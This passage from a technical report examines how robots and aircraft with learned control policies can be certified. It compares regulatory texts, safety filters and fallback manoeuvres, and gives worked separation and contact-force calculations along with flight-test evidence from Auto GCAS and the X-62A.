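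The requirements due in 2028 might also apply to some task policies. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a program that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy.

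By the same reasoning, the corridor robot's driving policy might be a safety component if nothing else prevents a collision. If the robot has a reliable filter, the manufacturer could argue that a failure of the policy alone doesn't endanger anyone. It isn't clear whether authorities would accept this.

The Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the AI Act's requirements address. A deterministic network can also be unpredictable, like the regression policies whose outputs changed sharply after small changes in their input, so addressing this risk is not the same as requiring determinism.

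### Run-time assurance in aviation

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published in 2021 by the standards organisation ASTM, is voluntary in itself. It offers run-time assurance for complex functions, in which a monitor checks the aircraft during flight and switches to a trusted backup before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. This is an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers show before the aircraft flies that a function will behave correctly.

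ASTM's run-time assurance practice is intended for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. It still requires the components that provide run-time assurance to meet the assurance level set by the aircraft's safety assessment. The unassured function doesn't have to meet that level, so it could be a stochastic policy.

In a paper, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of them employees of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain the thinking behind the revision of this practice. These employees' involvement shows that regulators and manufacturers take the approach seriously, but it doesn't guarantee approval for any particular aircraft.

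European aviation law is also moving towards AI-specific rules. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components.

### What evidence does each part need?

The table compares what the texts ask for apart from determinism.

| Text | Legal force | Failure rate | Response time | Separate protective function |
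|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with EU law | A level for each safety function | Limited in practice by the need to stop in time | Yes |
| TR 5469 | Guidance | Sets no limit | Sets no limit | Describes it as one option |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | No numerical limit | Protective devices must keep people from reaching moving parts | Required where the risk of contact remains |
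| ASTM F3269-21 | Voluntary | Depends on the aircraft's safety assessment | The backup must act before the aircraft leaves its safe limits | Yes |

To certify the corridor robot this way, the manufacturer would split its controller into an unverified policy and a simpler filter with a fallback manoeuvre. It would need test results showing that the policy can do its job without the filter constantly stopping the robot.

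The evidence for the filter has to be much stronger. Engineers have to show that the robot can brake safely from every state the filter allows, given stated limits on braking, sensor error and human speed. They have to calculate the failure rates of the sensors, computer and brakes, and document how they developed and tested the software. They also need to guarantee a maximum response time.

The filter must keep working when the policy fails. If both run on one computer, a policy that uses up the memory or processor time could delay the filter. A separate computer with its own connection to the brakes avoids this problem, though the failure of a shared power supply could still stop both computers.

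Engineers usually make the filter deterministic because a fixed rule with a known response time is easier to analyse. The common claim that determinism is required may well come from this practice. Easier analysis is a good reason to avoid randomness in the filter, but it doesn't apply to the policy that the filter checks.

Certifying the policy itself would require this stronger evidence for the whole network. That may be realistic for a small controller with few inputs, but the closed-loop proofs described earlier don't scale to large generative policies.

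### When the protection depends on learned perception

A filter with a correct braking rule still can't protect a person its sensors miss. If the corridor robot uses a neural network to find people in camera images, the safety function itself includes an unverified part.

Even if the hardware works perfectly, the network can mistake a person in a white coat for part of the wall. If the robot meets ten people an hour and the network misses one in a million, that is 10⁻⁵ misses an hour, about 23 times the failure rate KEBA gives for SIL 2. Showing that the network is this good would take 3 million encounters without a miss, or 34 years of continuous driving at ten an hour.

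The texts don't exempt learned perception from the requirements for safety functions. Under ASTM's practice, perception that the monitor relies on would have to meet the monitor's assurance level. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessor to review self-evolving learned safety functions, but it doesn't explain how the assessor should decide whether a detector misses few enough people. TR 5469 distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional protection around AI, which stops a manufacturer from calling protection conventional when it depends on a neural network.

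The simplest solution is to use a sensor that doesn't need to recognise people. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest object, and the filter can treat every object as a person. The camera and its network still help the policy choose a route, but the brakes don't depend on them. This robot will sometimes slow down more than it needs to, for example near a trolley. A scanner that measures only at ankle height can miss an outstretched arm, so the manufacturer still has to show that the sensors cover every part of the robot that could hit someone.

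### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Stopping is a good fallback for a wheeled robot, but a two-legged robot may fall on someone if its motors lose power. IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. BSI identifies the same gap in the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks.

The Machinery Regulation normally requires the power to the motors to be off once a machine has stopped. It also allows an "operational stop", in which the motors stay powered while the control system monitors and maintains the stop. A balancing robot could use this to stand still, but its balance controller, sensors and power supply would then be part of the safety function. If the balance controller is a neural policy, the manufacturer can no longer leave it unverified behind a simple filter. If the robot sat down before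 switching off, it would depend on the controller for less time, but someone would still have to show that it can sit down safely from any position.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under review. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 and is expected to take three years, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a two-legged delivery robot in a hospital corridor.

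## What does each route cost on a real robot?

Nearly all the evidence from real machines concerns protective layers around unverified controllers. Such layers already work in factories and military aircraft, where most of them guard fixed programs or human pilots instead of learned policies. Their drawbacks are still informative, because the layer doesn't depend on what it guards. The closed-loop proofs and failure bounds described earlier come from simulation, so much less is known about the drawbacks they would have on hardware.

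### How far away must a person be?

Factories commonly use one of two methods to let people work near a moving robot arm. Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow enough that contact is harmless.

With separation monitoring, the robot has to start stopping as soon as a person comes within the protective separation distance S. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, work it out for a KUKA arm with a formula from the technical specification for collaborative robots:

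S = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, which engineers take as 1.6 metres per second if no sensor measures it. The robot moves at speed v_r, takes t_r to react and t_s to stop, and travels a distance d_s while braking. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 puts this calculation in a normative annex, so a robot that relies on separation monitoring has to follow it to conform.

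The next table leaves out C and Z, which were zero or negligible for the KUKA arm. The slow arm's stopping time is inferred from the distance Svarny and colleagues give. The corridor robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, as before.

| Robot | Speed | Reaction time | Stopping time | Person covers | Robot covers | Distance S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, fast | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.43 s | 0.85 m | 0.32 m | 1.17 m |
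| Arm, slow | 0.42 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.22 s | 0.51 m | 0.09 m | 0.60 m |
| Corridor robot, fast | 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 s | 1.76 m | 0.60 m | 2.36 m |
| Corridor robot, slow | 0.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.96 m | 0.18 m | 1.14 m |

In every row, the person covers most of the distance. Slowing down helps mainly because the robot then stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. Stronger brakes have the same effect and let the robot keep its speed, but a heavy arm can't always brake harder without damaging its drive or dropping its load.

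The result depends on accurate stopping figures. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of only 0.236 metres for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds, and stops in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres. The stopping time and distance are inconsistent, because an arm that slows evenly from that speed in 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres. Correcting this raises the total to 0.44 metres, before any allowance for sensor error or a reaching hand.

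The safe separation also depends on the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in the 0.53 seconds that the fast KUKA arm needs to react and stop, so at a separation of 1.17 metres they can reach the arm while it is still moving.

### How hard may the robot touch someone?

For power and force limiting, the engineer treats a collision as two masses that meet through a spring, which represents the body's tissue. The spring has to absorb the energy of the impact:

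½ · μ · v² = F² / (2k), so v = F / √(μ · k)

F is the largest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and μ combines the two masses through 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot.

For a blow to the chest, Svarny and colleagues use a mass of 40 kilograms for the person and 11.95 kilograms, half the mass of the arm, for the robot. This gives a reduced mass μ of 9.2 kilograms. Over a contact area of 1 square centimetre, the pressure limit permits a force of 240 newtons. With a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the highest permitted speed is 0.50 metres per second. The team chose 0.42 to leave a margin.

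Changing the tool can matter more than changing the policy. A gripper edge with a quarter of that contact area would reduce the permitted force and speed to a quarter, which puts the speed limit at about 0.13 metres per second. With the original gripper, a 5-kilogram load would reduce the limit to about 0.44 metres per second. The engineer has to redo this calculation for new tools and loads even if nobody retrains the policy.

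Svarny and colleagues combined the two methods on the real arm while a person repeatedly replaced an object in its workspace. The arm worked at full speed until any tracked part of the person's upper body came within about 1.33 metres, and then slowed to 0.42 metres per second. It stopped only if the person's head came within 0.60 metres, because the specification allows no contact between a moving robot and the head. Over 20 repetitions of the task, this protective arrangement was faster than the four others they tried.

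A simpler system that measures distance from the robot's base has to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 metres, so it stops an arm moving at full speed when a person is still 1.97 metres away. The shorter distances require a sensor that locates individual parts of the person's body. Svarny and colleagues used a depth camera and a neural network for this, but neither had a safety rating, so a factory couldn't have relied on their setup.

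Formal methods need the same information. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that, like PACS, compute everywhere the robot and the person could go. These systems let an arm keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away, but only if they receive continuous measurements of the person's pose.

### How much production time does protection cost?

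The size of the protected area affects output in two opposite ways. A small area forces the robot to move slowly because it has less room to stop. A large area allows full speed, but it also includes places where people walk past, and the robot stops each time someone does.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, choose the area by adding up both losses:

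loss = c_s · (stops per hour) + c_p · (1 − v / v_nominal)

where c_s is the time lost per stop and c_p is the cost of running below the nominal speed. For example, 20 stops an hour that cost 15 seconds each waste 8.3% of the hour. If a smaller area reduces this to 5 stops but makes the robot 5% slower, the total loss is about 7.1%, so the smaller area is slightly better. With fewer passers-by, the larger one would win.

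When a robot is installed, an engineer can't know how many people will pass by it. Bajrami and colleagues therefore put a camera in two working production cells and recorded people's movements over several shifts. They replayed these movements against different protected areas and counted the stops each area would have caused. In one cell, their program proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells during the test period.

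This measurement comes from real production, but the researchers who took it also developed the method, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing all the data. They call the result indicative because it comes from only two cells.

Laboratory experiments have produced larger savings. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Scalera and co-authors in which the protected area changed continuously with the robot's motion. Total task time fell by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed area and by up to 26.5% compared with another adaptive method. At most, the task took about two and a half times as long with the fixed area. The experiments assumed accurate tracking of the person, which is difficult on a crowded factory floor.

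None of these figures measures the loss from protection alone, because each compares one protected robot with another. The best evidence on that loss is the real-arm test of PACS described earlier, where task success was about the same with and without the filter.

### Why factories leave their safety settings alone

Despite the 9% gain, Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond their two partners. Even the partners were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, since any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers also encountered concerns about filming workers.

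A survey of German system integrators, which they cite, found the same obstacle. Three quarters of respondents said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, and 43.8% of the implementation problems they reported were directly related to the risk assessment. Two thirds expected safety data to help with that assessment, but only 32% thought it worth using such data to reassess a robot already in operation.

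This is an argument for giving a learned policy a filter whose settings can stay the same after retraining. The engineer still has to check at least that the old risk assessment describes what the robot now does. If the new policy carries heavier objects or uses a sharper tool, the contact limits change, and a new task may bring people closer to the robot.

The two partners agreed to the camera because it had no control over the robot. The existing laser scanner still triggered every stop, and a safety engineer reviewed each proposed change. A camera error could therefore lead to a bad proposal but couldn't disable the scanner's stops.

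### A protective layer in military service

Fighter aircraft provide the clearest record of a protective layer in everyday use. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops a pilot from flying into the ground, for instance after losing consciousness in a hard turn. According to NASA, which helped develop it, the system first warns the pilot and, if the pilot doesn't react, locks the controls, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot corresponds to the unverified policy, and the recovery manoeuvre is the fallback.

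The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths occur when a working aircraft hits the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The saves happened in service, while the 98% is a claim by one of the system's developers about what it could do. Neither figure shows how often the system took over when it didn't need to.

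Unnecessary interventions are a serious drawback because pilots who find them annoying or dangerous may stop trusting the system. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found from interviews with test pilots that trust depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations and on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do. A 2025 evaluation of a NASA system for small civil aircraft, *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, judged it on both protection and nuisance. These goals conflict because a system that intervenes only at the last moment rarely disturbs the pilot but has little room for error in its terrain map or aircraft model.

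*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) describes 20 years of development and testing, and the first F-16s in service received the system in 2014. Weber reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) that the system will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s, which spreads the effort over a large fleet. A company that builds 50 delivery robots couldn't justify a similar effort, but a wheeled robot that can brake to a stop needs a much simpler fallback.

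### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, has flown under the control of learned agents since December 2022. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran much of this work in its Air Combat Evolution programme. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The agents flew the aircraft with its existing system of "safety trips" in place. The Air Current, an aviation news service, explains that engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and that it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that every flight test was therefore no riskier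 than normal flying in an F-16.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour and that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the agent during the dogfights. The protective layer may still have intervened, since its trips work automatically. Neither Kohler nor The Air Current's published introduction reports how often the trips activated, which would be the most useful figure for judging how well the agents behaved.

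Kohler also presents the flights as proof that "non-deterministic" artificial intelligence can be safe in aerospace. The term could mean that the agents drew their actions at random in flight, or only that they were hard to predict. Either way, the safety case rested on the trips and the pilots, so a stochastic agent would have needed no additional proof.

The main benefit was quick retraining. During the first 12 flights, in December 2022, engineers switched between agents in minutes. An official quoted by AFRL said the team could update an agent with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours, without raising new airworthiness or safety issues. The official credited the safety trips for this. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers later retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight.

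Despite this speed, the programme took a lot of work. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight, but doesn't separate the agents from the rest of the software. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that tests on the X-62A are too slow and expensive for the Air Force's plan to build more than 1,000 autonomous combat aircraft, and that training agents for Air Combat Evolution could take years. The programme also still needed real flights because simulation wasn't accurate enough. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulated results.

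*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, a hazard analysis from 2022, examined a proposed formation flight with a neural controller. The proposal relied on two automatic layers of protection and a trained safety pilot as the final fallback, but a commercial robot can't carry a pilot. It also required the team to plan and simulate every scenario beforehand. The analysis covered only a demonstration, and an operational system would need a broader one.

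Uncrewed aircraft need more safety layers in place of a pilot. Thomas (2024) describes three for the XQ-58A, a jet drone that flew with a neural-network agent. Engineers trained the agent in simulation to stay within limits, clipped its commands to a permitted range, and added trips that disabled it if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits. The agent also checked those limits and could disable itself.

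### What happened when a barrier filter flew

The safety trips take control away all at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler layer on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their filter, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees. At each moment, the filter predicts this turn and computes h, the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during it. If h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. With β = 1, the backup's share is 5% at h = 3, 37% at h = 1, and 100% at h = 0.

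Averaging a left turn and a right turn can send the aircraft straight ahead, as happened with the corridor robot, but the proof still holds because the method uses only the backup command at the boundary. The method also avoids the computationally intensive derivatives that many barrier filters need, which made it practical for a model with eight state variables.

Over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and never crossed the virtual fence. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but their measurements also show several costs:

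- The load factor, which measures the acceleration the pilot feels, went over its limit by fractions of a g. The filter had kept the command within the limit, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model.
- Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup.
- The filter began to intervene quite far above the altitude floor, which took away airspace the pilot could have used safely.

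An additional margin would prevent the overshoot, and a stronger backup response would reduce the bobbing, but either change would leave the pilot with even less control.

The developers evaluated the tests together with the Test Pilot School, and Singletary runs a company that sells safety software for robots. Even if the tests were independent and representative, fourteen successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 19%. The tests also involved human pilots throughout. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related barrier filter supervised a neural controller, but only on a simulated X-62A and after the researchers had tuned it to keep within the limits.

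### Robots that can't simply stop

An aircraft needs airspeed to stay up, so its fallback has to be a movement it can continue safely. For a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the turning radius and load factor are

R = V² / (g · tan φ) and n = 1 / cos φ

An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of 2.4 kilometres, and the pilot feels 2 g. At 75 degrees, the radius falls to 1.1 kilometres, but the load rises to 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit in the Guardrails tests. The limit that protects the pilot therefore determines how far from the fence the aircraft must start to turn. The time it takes to roll into the turn adds to this distance. So does a tailwind, which the Guardrails model does not include.

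A quadrotor can stop in the air. Singletary and colleagues describe earlier outdoor flights in which one braked from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual fence. Stopping from 100 kilometres per hour at a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared takes about 39 metres. But a hovering drone still needs working motors, a charged battery and a good estimate of its position. If any of these fails, the fallback does not protect people below.

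For a walking robot, the fallback depends on where the next foot lands. In a simple textbook model, the robot's mass sits on top of a weightless leg at height z. If the mass moves forward at speed v, the robot can come to rest only by placing its foot at a distance

x = v · √(z / g)

ahead of the mass. With z = 0.9 metres, the foot has to land 0.3 metres ahead at 1 metre per second and 0.6 metres ahead at 2. The second step may be longer than the leg can manage in time, and there may be a patient's foot or a wet patch of floor at that spot. A verifier would have to show that from every permitted state the robot can reach a suitable place, that the surface will hold, and that the joints can produce the required force. For the wheeled corridor robot, it has to check only the braking distance.

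Developers usually simplify the problem. Singletary and colleagues cite research that computes safe commands for a much simpler machine, such as a point that can move in any direction, and uses an ordinary controller to make a drone, a four-legged robot or a hopping robot follow them. This has worked in demonstrations and has theoretical support, but the guarantee depends on how closely the real robot follows the simple one. If the real robot slips, the error can exceed the margin just when the robot needs its fallback.

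The other common solution is to keep people away from the robot, as the planned standard for balancing robots does by excluding the public. The robot then can't work in places such as hospital corridors, which is a bigger drawback than any slowdown from a filter.

### Vehicles in traffic

A car can normally stop, but the number of possible traffic situations makes it impractical to prove its whole policy safe. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, therefore checks actions while the vehicle is moving, and only for its current situation. She tested two general approaches on hardware, and both were fast enough to run in real time. These were research tests, so they don't establish what such a system would cost in commercial service.

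The engineer still has to write down what "safe" means, which Krasowski describes as tedious. A road vehicle, for example, has to obey traffic rules as well as avoid collisions.

She illustrates the effect on progress with a drawing of a vehicle whose path crosses that of a moving obstacle. With a hard guarantee, the vehicle slows down, lets the obstacle pass and reaches its goal later than with a probabilistic guarantee. The drawing isn't a measurement, but we can estimate the delay for the corridor robot. A 20-metre passage takes 20 seconds at full speed. Suppose the robot brakes to a stop at 1 metre per second squared, waits 3 seconds for someone to pass, and accelerates again at 0.5 metres per second squared. Braking adds half a second and accelerating adds one, so the passage takes 24.5 seconds, or 22% longer. Most of the delay is waiting time, which a faster computer wouldn't reduce.

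### Proof and testing without a filter

An engineer can do without a filter by verifying a fixed policy instead. Verification needs no additional computer on the robot, and verifiers can finish small simulated examples in seconds or hours. But training may not produce a policy that passes, as Corsi and colleagues found with their navigation policies.

On hardware, the proof would also be vulnerable to the kind of modelling error that caused the X-62A's overshoots, with no separate layer to catch it.

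The effort needed to test a policy depends on how long each trial takes. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires 299 runs without a failure, which would take the corridor robot about 1 hour and 40 minutes. The same number of trials on an aircraft would be a major programme. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports 27 interceptions by an agent over eight flights in April 2026. Lockheed Martin, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, called its agents effective and reliable. If all 27 interceptions were independent, used the same agent and went without a failure, they would show at 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10.5%. At the same pace, 299 interceptions would take 89 flights.

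When a policy is retrained, the count of its tests starts again from zero. Engineers updated the earlier X-62A agents every day, so the 21 flights of 2022 and 2023 can't count as 21 tests of a single policy. The team could update the agents that often because the safety trips removed the need for statistical evidence about each new agent before it flew.

In the following table, "no hardware figure" marks costs that none of these deployments or experiments measured.

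| Cost | Proof of a fixed policy | Bound on a random policy's failures, by testing | Unverified policy behind a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling and engineering | No hardware figure | No motion model, but tests must match real use | 20 years of development and testing for Auto GCAS |
| Sensing | No hardware figure | Nothing beyond what the policy uses | A scanner for fixed areas, or continuous body tracking for shorter distances |
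| Computing while the robot runs | Only the policy itself | Only the policy itself | 0.2 milliseconds per check for PACS |
| Lost speed or success | No hardware figure | None from the testing itself | No measurable loss of success for PACS on a real arm, and 9% more output after resizing the protected area in two factory cells |
| After retraining | Repeat the proof | Repeat the tests: 299 runs for a failure rate below 1%, or about 89 flights at the X-62A's pace | New agents flew within hours on the X-62A |
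| If assumptions fail | The proof no longer applies, with no hardware figure for the consequences | The measured rate no longer applies, with no hardware figure for the consequences | Small overshoots of the load limit in the Guardrails flights, with a pilot on board as backup |
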